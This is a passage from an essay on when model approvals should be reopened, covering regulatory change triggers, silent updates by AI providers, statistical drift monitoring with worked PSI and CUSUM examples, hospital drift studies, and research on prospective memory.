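The case for a new assessment is stronger on the other question, whether the switch affects compliance. The Act requires human oversight, and nobody now looks at the applicants whom the tool rejects. The retailer could still argue that choosing a setting does not change the system. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a company lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own interface, but leaves open whether that is a substantial modification.

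The GDPR is clearer. Article 35(11) requires the retailer to revisit its impact assessment because the risk to applicants has changed. A low score used to put an applicant near the bottom of the pile, and now it leads to a refusal. Article 22 also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person, so the retailer needs to check whether it may reject applicants this way at all.

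The other rules are less useful here. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the switch does not change that model, so its provider has no reason to update a Model Report or even to know about the switch. The FDA has no role because the tool is not a medical device. However, if the retailer used the tool for jobs in New York City, the switch could bring it under the city's yearly audit law for the first time, because that law covers tools when an employer relies on their output alone.

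| Rule | Effect of the switch | Who judges it first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably a new assessment, unless the original one covered automatic rejection | The retailer |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A review of the impact assessment | The retailer |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Possibly a first bias audit | The retailer |
| EU code of practice | None, because the model has not changed | The model's provider |
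| FDA change control plan | None, because the tool is not a medical device | Nobody |

The retailer could write a better trigger that reopens the approval whenever a person no longer reads applications before they are refused. Nobody would have to judge whether the change was large enough, because whether a person reads the applications is a yes-or-no question.

### Who decides whether a change matters

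Wherever one of these rules applies to the hiring tool, the retailer that made the change also decides whether it triggers a review. This is the main objection to event-driven review. The manager switched on automatic rejection to save her recruiters time. The approval is reopened only if she concludes that her own change was significant enough, and reopening it means more work, a delay and perhaps an order to switch automatic rejection off again. Even if she is honest, she may decide that she only changed a setting and that no review is needed.

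Companies that develop AI models have the same discretion. Kwon and Casper report that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework describing the criteria that trigger an update and how they determine that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The states thus require a trigger but let developers write and apply it themselves. Publishing the criteria has some value because outsiders can object to a weak rule and a company will find it harder to adjust the rule after the event.

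A developer can also make a large change in small steps. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with more training, new tools and new ways of working. By March its capabilities may be very different, although the company judged each adjustment immaterial. Regulators would have another chance to notice the change in the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that both states require, but those summaries do not include the underlying test data.

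Part of the problem is the choice of baseline. Suppose a vendor must review its hiring tool when an update cuts the share of older applicants on the shortlist by more than five percentage points. Four updates that each cut the share by three points would lower it by twelve points without triggering a review. If the rule compared each version with the last approved one, the second update would trigger a review because the share would have fallen by six points. Schnurr suggests a different safeguard for the AI Act, in which the provider would periodically check whether a series of small updates had added up to a substantial modification. This would in effect add a scheduled check to catch changes that the listed events missed. Schnurr adds that the benefit has to be weighed against the extra compliance work.

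A hiring-tool vendor that acknowledges a substantial modification carries out the new assessment itself, so there is still no outside check. Under the Act, the Commission can later require outside bodies to assess these systems.

The Omnibus includes a trigger that an outsider controls. The AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can now end an investigation by making a company's promises binding. Under the new Article 75b, it may reopen the case if the facts behind its decision change materially, if the company breaks its promises, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office can act on its own initiative, so the company does not decide whether a change was material. But the AI Office must still learn of the change, and it may have to learn of it from the company.

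### What AI companies disclose about updates

A retailer whose vendor rents a model from an AI company can only respond to a change in that model if it learns of the change. Abraham and Bucknall examined how much outsiders can find out. They define a silent update, in essence, as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider has not publicly disclosed. (Even their definition includes the word "materially", which is hard to avoid in this field.)

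They scored nine companies that offer their own models over the internet: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One author answered 29 questions about each company, such as whether customers can fix the exact version they use, whether a public log records changes in behaviour, and whether safety tests refer to identifiable versions. Most questions were worth one point and some up to three, for a maximum of 37. This author relied on public documents and ordinary customer access, gave evidence for each score, and used archived web pages where current documentation was insufficient or had changed. The other author then audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies.

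The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's service was partly behind a waiting list, which limited what the researchers could check. The percentage is a rough guide to openness and does not measure how often companies make silent updates. It also reflects practices such as giving notice before retiring a model, and a company can give generous notice while revealing little about changes to models still in service.

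Eight of the nine companies kept a public log of changes, but only two used it to flag changes relevant to safety. Seven published numerical results from safety tests. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation.

OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-5 gives results for systems it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version of the model, but the report does not specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the version customers receive, because it stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures on dangerous capabilities were the highest results across several internal versions, and customers could not independently check that they were receiving the version it had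 tested.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models for customers) on four questions about what they reveal. Six scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts often lower the precision to save money, and this can affect the model's answers.

The researchers measured what outsiders could see at one time, so a low score doesn't show that a company has changed its models in secret. But an organisation that wants to reopen its approval when a supplier changes a model needs to know which model is running, and at all nine companies it would have to take the supplier's word for that.

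Outsiders who try to check for themselves may break their contracts. Six of the nine companies have terms that either forbid benchmarking (testing a model on standard tasks) or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere had the highest percentage score after the researchers excluded questions that did not apply to it, and it expressly prohibits benchmarking.

### Three triggers in place of "material change"

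Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace the phrase "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty.

A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation when a model's results on a set of tests shifted by more than a set amount, when it refused markedly more or fewer requests in a fixed set of safety questions, or when it gained a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documents when the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a threshold. A component trigger would require the provider to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to the parts around the model, such as its standing instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can use.

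The component trigger is the best answer to the materiality problem because nobody has to judge how large a change is. If the provider edits the standing instructions, it has to disclose the edit, and customers can work out whether it matters to them. An edit that is trivial for a travel company may be serious for a vendor of hiring software.

The proposal has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their thresholds are illustrations, and someone would have to decide which behaviours are worth testing. Providers might tune their models to do well on the official tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The triggers work better for models that a company runs on its own servers than for models that anyone can download and alter. The proposal would also leave restrictive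 contracts in place, so the researchers want a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

The component trigger would also rely on a log kept by the provider, and an outsider who cannot tell which version is running cannot tell whether the log is complete. None of the three triggers would have helped with the retailer's hiring tool, because the customer made the change and the model stayed the same.

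### Replies to the objection

Defenders of materiality tests reply that telling users about every update would be worse. Andrea Ferrario and Joshua Hatherley argue in *Update Opacity* that it would overload users with information of little value and disrupt their work. A doctor treating an emergency, for example, may have access to the notes on the latest update but no realistic chance to read them. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject a freeze on updates, because a system that never changes will gradually fit the world less well. On this view, somebody has to decide which changes matter, and the practical questions are who decides, what threshold they use, and whom they tell.

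That is a good argument against sending every notice to every user, but a weaker one against recording every change, because the hospital's validation team can still use a log that the doctor never opens.

Schnurr argues that if the Commission reads "substantial modification" too broadly, companies will avoid updates that would improve their systems, for fear of a new round of compliance work. His paper appears in a series that received support or input from CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. They have an obvious interest in a narrow reading, though Schnurr states that the views are his own. The concern is still reasonable, because a vendor that discovers its tool is unfair to older applicants and retrains it should not face a heavier burden than a competitor that finds the same fault and leaves it alone.

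Another reply is that a company can decide earlier which changes are minor. When a manufacturer agrees a change control plan with the FDA, it makes this decision before it has a particular update to defend, and a regulator reads the draft. This works for changes that the company can predict. For the rest, a regulator or an internal auditor could check a sample of the changes that managers had called immaterial, perhaps without warning. A manager is likely to take more care over her reasons if she expects that somebody may read them.

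Abraham and Bucknall expect AI companies to resist stricter triggers because fixed thresholds raise costs, expose companies to more audits and leave them less freedom to adjust their products. The researchers respond that the pharmaceutical, medical device and aviation industries already work under formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

They also found evidence that better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. A customer who records the hash when approving a tool can check months later whether the same version is still running, without relying on the supplier's view of whether a change is material. This check would not have revealed the retailer's switch to automatic rejection, because the switch did not change the model's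 files.

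## Review when measurements show a change

Doctors in intensive care use prediction models to spot sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, one such model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients when used on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019 than it had on patients from the earlier period. This decline did not require a change to the software, its purpose or the law, so a list of trigger events could easily have missed it. A program that compares each month's results with the original tests might detect one extra missed case per 100 patients, which a doctor would hardly notice.

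Measured triggers reopen an approval when a monitored statistic crosses a threshold. They can catch the effects of an event that nobody thought to report. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening study in which a software update to the X-ray equipment tripled the share of women whom an AI system would recall for further tests, although the AI model itself had not changed. A hospital's AI team might never hear about such an update, but it could detect the change by monitoring its recall rate.

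A trigger based on measurements also removes some of the discretion that weakens event-driven review. The retail manager who switched on automatic rejection had to decide whether her own change was significant. If the retailer had set a limit on the monthly rejection rate, a program would have checked the rate against it, whatever she thought of the change. Someone still has to choose the statistic and the limit, and both choices are harder than they seem.

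### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

The lender's shift to younger applicants is a change in inputs, which statisticians call covariate drift. The model now scores a different mix of people, although people with the same details may repay as before. If interest rates rise and borrowers with the same incomes and credit histories start to default more often, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, even if the application forms look exactly as they did last year. Rotalinti and colleagues call this concept drift.

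Only changes in inputs can be seen before outcomes are known. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5 per cent over the next twelve months. The lender must wait twelve months to learn whether about five of them defaulted. Banks check inputs in the meantime because the applications are already on file.

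An input check is only an indirect sign of trouble, so it can raise a false alarm when inputs change but the model still works well, or miss a decline when inputs stay the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the inputs to a model that predicts whether customers will repay their arrears may stay stable for some time while inflation is already making repayment harder.

Sometimes only the measurement has changed. Suppose a model treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk, and a new lender checks everybody's file for a marketing campaign. Each person now has one more enquiry, so those who already had two look high-risk, although nobody's finances have changed. This looks the same in the statistics as a real change in the applicants, so someone has to investigate.

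A change in inputs can matter even if the model stays accurate. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that when doctors treat everyone above a fixed risk level, a different mix of patients can greatly change the number they treat, even though the model still ranks patients correctly. Likewise, the lender could refuse twice as many people even if its model were no less accurate than before.

### The population stability index

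Lenders most often check inputs with the population stability index, or PSI. The lender sorts the applicants in its original data into groups, or bins, and records the share in each. Later it sorts new applicants into the same bins and calculates:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

In the formula, qⱼ is the original share in bin j, Pⱼ is the current share, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all bins. A bin adds zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk.

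Suppose the lender divides its past applicants into four age groups of equal size, and then finds that the youngest group makes up 40 per cent of this month's applicants.

| Age group | Original share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second oldest | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Second youngest | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Youngest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
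| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.133 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's 0.13 counts as small. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that lenders use these cut-offs without considering how often the cut-offs produce false alarms or miss real changes.

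The objection matters most when samples are small. Even if the population has not changed, chance will shift the proportion of a month's applicants in each bin, and these shifts tend to be larger when there are fewer applicants. If the original shares are treated as exact, the average PSI produced by chance alone is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. With ten bins and 100 applicants, that average is 0.09, just under the first cut-off of 0.1, and chance takes the index above the cut-off in more than a third of months.

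The meaning of the lender's 0.13 therefore depends on the number of applicants, which the rule of thumb does not take into account. With 40 applicants, chance would produce a value at least that high about one month in six, but with 4,000, chance would be practically ruled out as the explanation.

A lender can find a better cut-off by simulation, using a method from du Pisanie and colleagues. A program needs only the original shares and the number of applicants in the new sample. It draws a simulated month of that many applicants from the original shares, calculates the PSI, and repeats this many thousands of times. The cut-off is the PSI that only 5 per cent of the simulated months exceed. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the PSI with a measure based on the chi-square test, a standard way of comparing observed counts with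 expected ones.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a significance test can detect a real change that is too small to be material. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of the 100,000 customers in a model's original data are men, and men make up 50.5 per cent of a later sample of the same size. A conventional statistical test gives a p-value of 0.15 per cent, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The change is almost certainly real, but few lenders would reopen an approval over half a percentage point.

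Some measures are meant to capture the size of a change regardless of sample size. One is the overlap between the old and new distributions, which du Pisanie and colleagues recommend because staff without statistical training can understand it. The lender calculates it by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each of its four age groups, which gives 15 + 20 + 25 + 25, or 85 per cent. Du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a weighted effect size and suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The lender's is about 0.17. The same change is therefore "small" by one rule of thumb and practically significant by another, so the lender should choose a measure before it sees the numbers.

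The choice of what to monitor also matters. If younger applicants push the average predicted risk up while higher incomes push it down, the average may not change, and an analyst who watched only the average would miss both changes.

### Small changes that add up

A monthly limit considers each month separately, so it can miss a slow decline in which no single month looks bad enough. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for this. It keeps a running total, S, of how far results have exceeded what the organisation is prepared to tolerate:

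new S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + new value − baseline − allowance)

The baseline is the normal level, and the allowance is an excess small enough to ignore. Suppose the lender has a senior underwriter recheck a random sample of the model's decisions every month and record the percentage she considers wrong. The baseline is 10 per cent, the allowance is 2 percentage points, and the lender will review the model when S reaches 8.

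| Month | Error rate | Error rate minus 12 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 14% | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 15% | 3 | 8 |

The chart triggers a review in month 5. A rule requiring review only when a single month's error rate reached 16 per cent would not have triggered one in any month.

Because S can't fall below zero, a run of good months doesn't build up credit that could hide a later decline. If the error rate returned to 10 per cent, S would fall by 2 points a month. A sudden failure still registers quickly, since one month at 20 per cent would raise S from 0 to 8. But a steady error rate of 12 per cent would never trigger a review, because the allowance cancels out the extra 2 points every month. By choosing this allowance, the lender accepts one extra mistake in every fifty decisions.

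The settings also have to suit the size of the sample. If the underwriter rechecks 100 decisions a month and the true error rate is 10 per cent, the measured rate will typically vary by about 3 percentage points from month to month by chance alone. That is more than the allowance, so the chart would eventually give a false alarm. With 2,500 decisions a month, the variation is about 0.6 points.

The lender could also set a lower level, so that someone looks at the cases when S reaches 4 and the approval is reopened when S reaches 8. Rotalinti and colleagues use warning and action thresholds in this way, and argue that the levels should depend on the harm at stake. More false positives may be acceptable in a screening tool, but even a small rise in missed cases could be dangerous in a tool that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

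### Testing every week

Frequent checks should catch problems sooner, but they also produce more false alarms. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the lender runs 52 independent weekly tests at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 93 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵²), and the lender should expect two or three. If it runs a separate weekly test for each of ten groups of applicants, it should expect about 26 a year. False alarms cost money to investigate, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore alarms.

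The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. Dividing the 5 per cent by 52 gives a weekly level of about 0.1 per cent and keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, but the lender will then miss more real changes or find them later. It also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward for a model that may stay in use for years.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents an "anytime-valid" test, which stays valid however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. If the model has not become worse by more than an agreed amount, the probability of any alarm over the monitor's whole life stays below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent.

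The test uses error rates or another measure of loss, so harmless changes in inputs do not affect it. For the lender, the test would work as follows.

1. The lender estimates the model's error rate from labelled test cases and calculates a cautious upper limit for it. Suppose the estimate is 10 per cent and the upper limit is 11 per cent.
2. It chooses how much deterioration it will tolerate, say 2 percentage points. The alarm line is then 13 per cent.
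3. As the true outcomes of new cases come in, it updates a cautious lower limit for the error rate in use. The method makes this limit wide enough to hold at every point in time at once.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower limit passes 13 per cent. By then, the evidence suggests that even a favourable reading of the new results is worse than an unfavourable reading of the old ones plus the tolerance.

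An ordinary confidence limit would not work for the third step. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran simulations with an error level of 10 per cent, recalculating the limits as new data came in. The ordinary limit had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10 per cent of runs, while their own limit stayed within the 10 per cent level.

They also tried the method on images. They trained a small neural network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, and tested for a 10-point rise in errors. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog reliably did significant harm. A monitor that raised an alarm at every visible change would have done so in many cases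 where the model was still performing acceptably. The researchers did not try the method on a system in live use.

A long good record can delay the alarm because, when conditions vary over time, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the lender's model ran for two years at 10 per cent and then jumped to 20 per cent, the average would take more than ten months to reach 13 per cent, assuming a steady number of cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to reduce this delay by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, but if a new test starts each week with a 1 per cent error level, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 weeks.

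Later work has focused on how quickly tests raise an alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that, on average, detects severe failures sooner than mild ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the Podkopaev and Ramdas test as its benchmark and aims to shorten the average detection delay while still limiting false alarms.

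### Trials on hospital data

Hospitals have tested drift detection more thoroughly than most organisations because they keep detailed records and the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed their mix of patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They ran an AI model that looks for 14 conditions and followed two signals through the first wave of the pandemic.

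One signal was the model's accuracy, measured by the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The other signal was a statistical test for drift, which compared recent X-rays and the model's outputs for them with earlier ones, and didn't require any diagnoses. The AUROC stayed fairly stable throughout, while the drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay.

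Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. The stable accuracy score covers only the 14 conditions on the model's list, so it can't establish that the drift was harmless and the alarm unnecessary, as a sceptic might conclude. COVID-19 was a new disease and wasn't on the list, so the model's failure to identify it couldn't lower the score. In April 2020, a hospital would have had good reason to reconsider how it used the model, whatever the AUROC. The drift alarm could have prompted that review, though the hospital would still have had to decide what to do.

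The trial also showed how much sample size matters. When the researchers artificially increased the share of male patients, the test never came close to flagging a change with samples of 500 images. With 4,000 images, it flagged one once they had enriched the sample with 40 per cent more men. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Adding 5 per cent more patients aged 18 to 35 set off the test, but it took 30 per cent more patients over 65. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and they warn that such a monitor might protect some groups better than others. They also didn't correct for repeated testing, so one alarm in their long series of tests deserves less weight than an alarm from a single test.

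Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained the model on records from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use on records from 2019 and 2020. Their detector compared the model's outputs over a moving two-week window, without needing to know which patients had died.

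Some results would have been hard to predict. The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. At another hospital, it found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. Those shifts coincided with worse predictions for several groups of patients, including a 0.12 fall in AUROC for people with respiratory disease. A list of trigger events might well have included the new troponin test, but probably not the change in how often doctors ordered the other tests.

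The study also found that retraining the model when a shift was detected gave better predictions than retraining it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. This supports using measurements as triggers, although when to retrain a model is a narrower decision than whether to keep using it. Subasri and colleagues also report that shift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating the model. An improvement is easier to believe than one of that size, which looks implausible because it would take a model from random guessing to almost perfect prediction. The researchers add that the best settings for their detector may not suit other hospitals or other predictions.

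These studies don't settle how to act on a drift alarm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-rays, examines what kind of change has occurred when monitors disagree, and what action that change justifies. A hospital could respond to an input alarm by checking the model's accuracy, and reopen the approval only if the check finds harm or if the model's task has changed, as it did with COVID-19.

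### The sepsis alerts in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its sepsis model, made by the health software company Epic, after nurses reported that it was alerting too often. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before the first case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

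The figures don't show that the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not test whether it had. With routine patients gone, those who remained were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed an alert. The researchers note that even correct alerts may be of limited use if the hospital's response assumes a bacterial infection and the patient has COVID-19.

People noticed the problem in this example, which is often used to argue for monitoring, and a statistic might not have been any faster. In the four weeks beginning with the week of the first case, the share of patients with alerts across the 24 hospitals was 9, 11, 15 and 21 per cent. A cumulative sum chart with a baseline of 9, an allowance of 2 and an alarm level of 8 would have read 0, 0, 4 and 14. It would have raised an alarm in the fourth week, at about the time Michigan paused its alerts. A more sensitive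 chart would have raised one earlier, but would also have given more false alarms in ordinary months. A monitor would have been more useful at a hospital where the nurses had not complained, or where nobody had listened to them.

Epic has since replaced the model. The first version used fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, while the second, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but results varied considerably between institutions, many alerts were false, and the number of alerts remained high. The study recommends local validation at each hospital. A hospital that used the national average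 as its baseline could mistake an ordinary local difference for drift or miss a real decline.

### Systems that use language models

These methods are harder to apply to a system that reads and writes free text. The PSI requires sorting data into bins, and there is no obvious way to do that with a month of customers' questions. Kore and colleagues caution that their results come only from chest X-rays, and call for tests on other kinds of data, including text.

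One option is to ask the system the same questions every week and measure how much the answers change. Abraham and Bucknall proposed a drift trigger for AI companies based on this idea. This test could reveal that a supplier has replaced the model, but not that customers have started asking about something new, because the test questions stay the same. To detect that, someone has to sample and grade real conversations.

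If another language model does the grading, an update to the grader can look like a change in the system, or hide one. Kore and colleagues raise a similar concern about software that works out diagnoses from radiologists' reports, since drift can affect the labels as well as the model. An organisation can keep a few hundred conversations that people have graded and periodically run the automatic grader on them again. If its grades for those conversations differ from before, the grader has changed.

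### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All the methods that measure harm directly require final outcomes, which the lender may wait a year to learn. An anytime-valid test can accept outcomes in late batches without producing more false alarms, but its warning will also be late. Rotalinti and colleagues list reliable detection with delayed or scarce outcomes among the unsolved problems.

Input checks can reduce the delay if the organisation uses them as a prompt to gather outcomes early. Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital could pay experts to label new cases only when a test detects drift. Similarly, the lender could have an underwriter reread a sample of applications when the PSI rises, or look at missed first payments as an early sign of default. Both kinds of evidence are available within weeks, though neither is as good as knowing who repaid.

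The sample must reflect the current population. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its mix of patients, and the model is wrong for 8 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The measured error rate is 9.2 per cent. If women later make up 90 per cent of patients and the hospital still checks 90 men and 10 women, the measured rate will stay at 9.2 per cent, although the true rate will have risen to 18.8 per cent.

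The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, which is the 5 per cent that the model predicted. The model estimated the average risk of the other 400 at 20 per cent. If their true risk was 6 per cent, the lender turned away hundreds of people who would have repaid, but its default figures would be the same as if the estimate were right. The woman whom the lender refused in March is in this group, so a monitor that uses only repayment records can't detect the mistake about her, however long it runs.

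Some statistical practice makes this worse. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a proposal to exclude groups that never receive credit from the bank when measuring stability, on the grounds that the accuracy of their scores doesn't affect the bank's profits. This makes sense for a bank that wants to avoid losses, but it removes the only people whose scores could show that the model was treating an applicant in one of those groups unfairly.

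The lender can learn about the applicants it refuses in a few ways. It could accept a small random share of those just below the cutoff and see whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of these loans. It could check credit records to see how refused applicants managed loans from other lenders, but this gives no information about those who found no other loan. Or it could have staff decide some of the refused cases without seeing the score, which would show where their decisions differ from the model's but not which decisions are right.

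### Predictions that change what happens

A useful prediction may also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients and correctly forecasts that 30 of them will die without extra care. Doctors respond to the alerts and save ten of those 30. The records then show 20 deaths, and the model appears to have overstated the risk. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version will underestimate the risk that such patients face without extra care.

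*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* explains that introducing an algorithm can change medical practice, and therefore the data the algorithm later receives. For sepsis models, Rotalinti and colleagues describe several such effects occurring together. Early treatment changes patients' condition, alerts change which tests doctors order, and the relation between test results and diagnoses changes. Even when a hospital can identify these causes, it can't easily work out how much each contributed to a fall in measured performance.

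The lender's model can also affect the defaults it predicts. If a high risk score leads to a higher interest rate, the larger repayments may push some borrowers into default and make the score look accurate. Monitoring would then show a low error rate, giving the lender no measured reason to reopen the approval. To test for this effect, the lender could offer the ordinary rate to a random group of borrowers with high risk scores and compare how often they default with how often the rest do.

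## Forgetting to check, and approvals that lapse unless renewed

The lender's January review, its list of trigger events and its monthly monitor all depend on somebody remembering to act. The head of validation has to open the file, the card team has to report that it has started using the score, and whoever receives the monitor's alert on a busy morning has to come back to it later. Psychologists call remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment prospective memory. *Prospective Memory, Sleep, and Age* cites an estimate that such failures make up 50 to 70 per cent of everyday memory problems in healthy adults.

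### Acting at a time and acting on a cue

Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, developed a laboratory method that many later experiments have adapted. Participants work on one task, such as deciding whether strings of letters are real words, and have to do something extra when a target appears, such as pressing a different key for the name of an animal. After the instructions, nobody reminds them of the extra task. In the paper's two experiments, older people remembered it as well as younger people did, although they did worse on ordinary memory tests. External memory aids and unfamiliar targets both improved performance.

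Those experiments used only cues. *Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 1995) also tested whether people remember to act at set times. Participants had to act every ten minutes in one experiment and whenever a particular word appeared in another. A third experiment tested both kinds of task with a new procedure. Older participants did worse than younger ones on the timed task but not on the cued one. The usual explanation is that the word reminds people of what they meant to do, whereas nothing reminds them when ten minutes have passed.

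Even a cue does not ensure that someone remembers to check. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* points out that when you meet a friend you have a message for, there is typically nobody there to tell you to search your memory for it.

Most laboratory studies have found that people of all ages are less reliable at remembering to act at a set time than at remembering to act on a cue. Loft, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, suspected that this depended on where the cue appeared. They gave 79 adults two tests, in an order that varied between participants. In one, a standard test, participants solved word puzzles and had to remember eight small errands. Some errands were due at a set time and others on a cue that appeared right in front of the participant, such as signing their name when the examiner showed them a red pen.

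The other test was a computer task set in a house. Participants added up household bills in the office while jobs came due in other rooms. One job was to empty the washing machine when its light turned purple, but they could see the light only by clicking through to the bathroom. Another was to stir the soup after eight minutes, and they could check a clock with one click. A second experiment repeated both tests with 45 people, 25 of whom were 65 or older.

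| Test | Correct when due on a cue | Correct when due at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, first experiment | 95% | 78% |
| House task, first experiment | 65% | 77% |
| Standard test, second experiment | 90% | 74% |
| House task, second experiment | 39% | 52% |

The usual order reversed when the cue was out of sight. Loft and colleagues explain that participants had to remember to look for the cue, and the clock gave them little help in deciding when to look because the cue could appear at any moment.

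In the first experiment, participants could identify the jobs almost nine times out of ten when asked afterwards. They knew what they were supposed to do but failed to do it at the time. If the same is true of a lender's staff, more training on the review policy will not help much.

The results need some caution because each block of the house task lasted 24 minutes and a job counted only if the participant did it within a 20-second window, whereas a model review falls due after months and can be a week late without much harm. Loft and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the task predicts everyday behaviour. Still, the lender's rule about a second department using the score closely resembles the washing machine job, because the cue appears in the card team's office and the head of validation will see it only if she thinks to look there.

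Outside the laboratory, people often remember their intentions by chance. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* describes a study that recorded how healthy people remembered something they intended to do at a set time. Something incidental prompted the memory 67 per cent of the time, it came to mind spontaneously 24 per cent of the time, and deliberate planning accounted for 9 per cent. The head of validation may well remember the January review because a colleague mentions the model over coffee, but colleagues have little reason to mention a model that runs without trouble.

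People can improve their chances of remembering a timed task by turning it into a cued one. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* notes that some participants do this when the conditions allow. A calendar alarm can serve as the cue, as long as the right person sees it.

The hardest case is a review with no date or message to prompt it and no one assigned to do it, such as a promise in the minutes to "look at the model again if it seems necessary". The participants in these experiments had accepted the task themselves. If the minutes name nobody, five committee members can each assume that another is watching the model, so none of them intends to check it. The failure rate for such reviews is therefore probably higher than in the laboratory.

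### Catheters that doctors forgot

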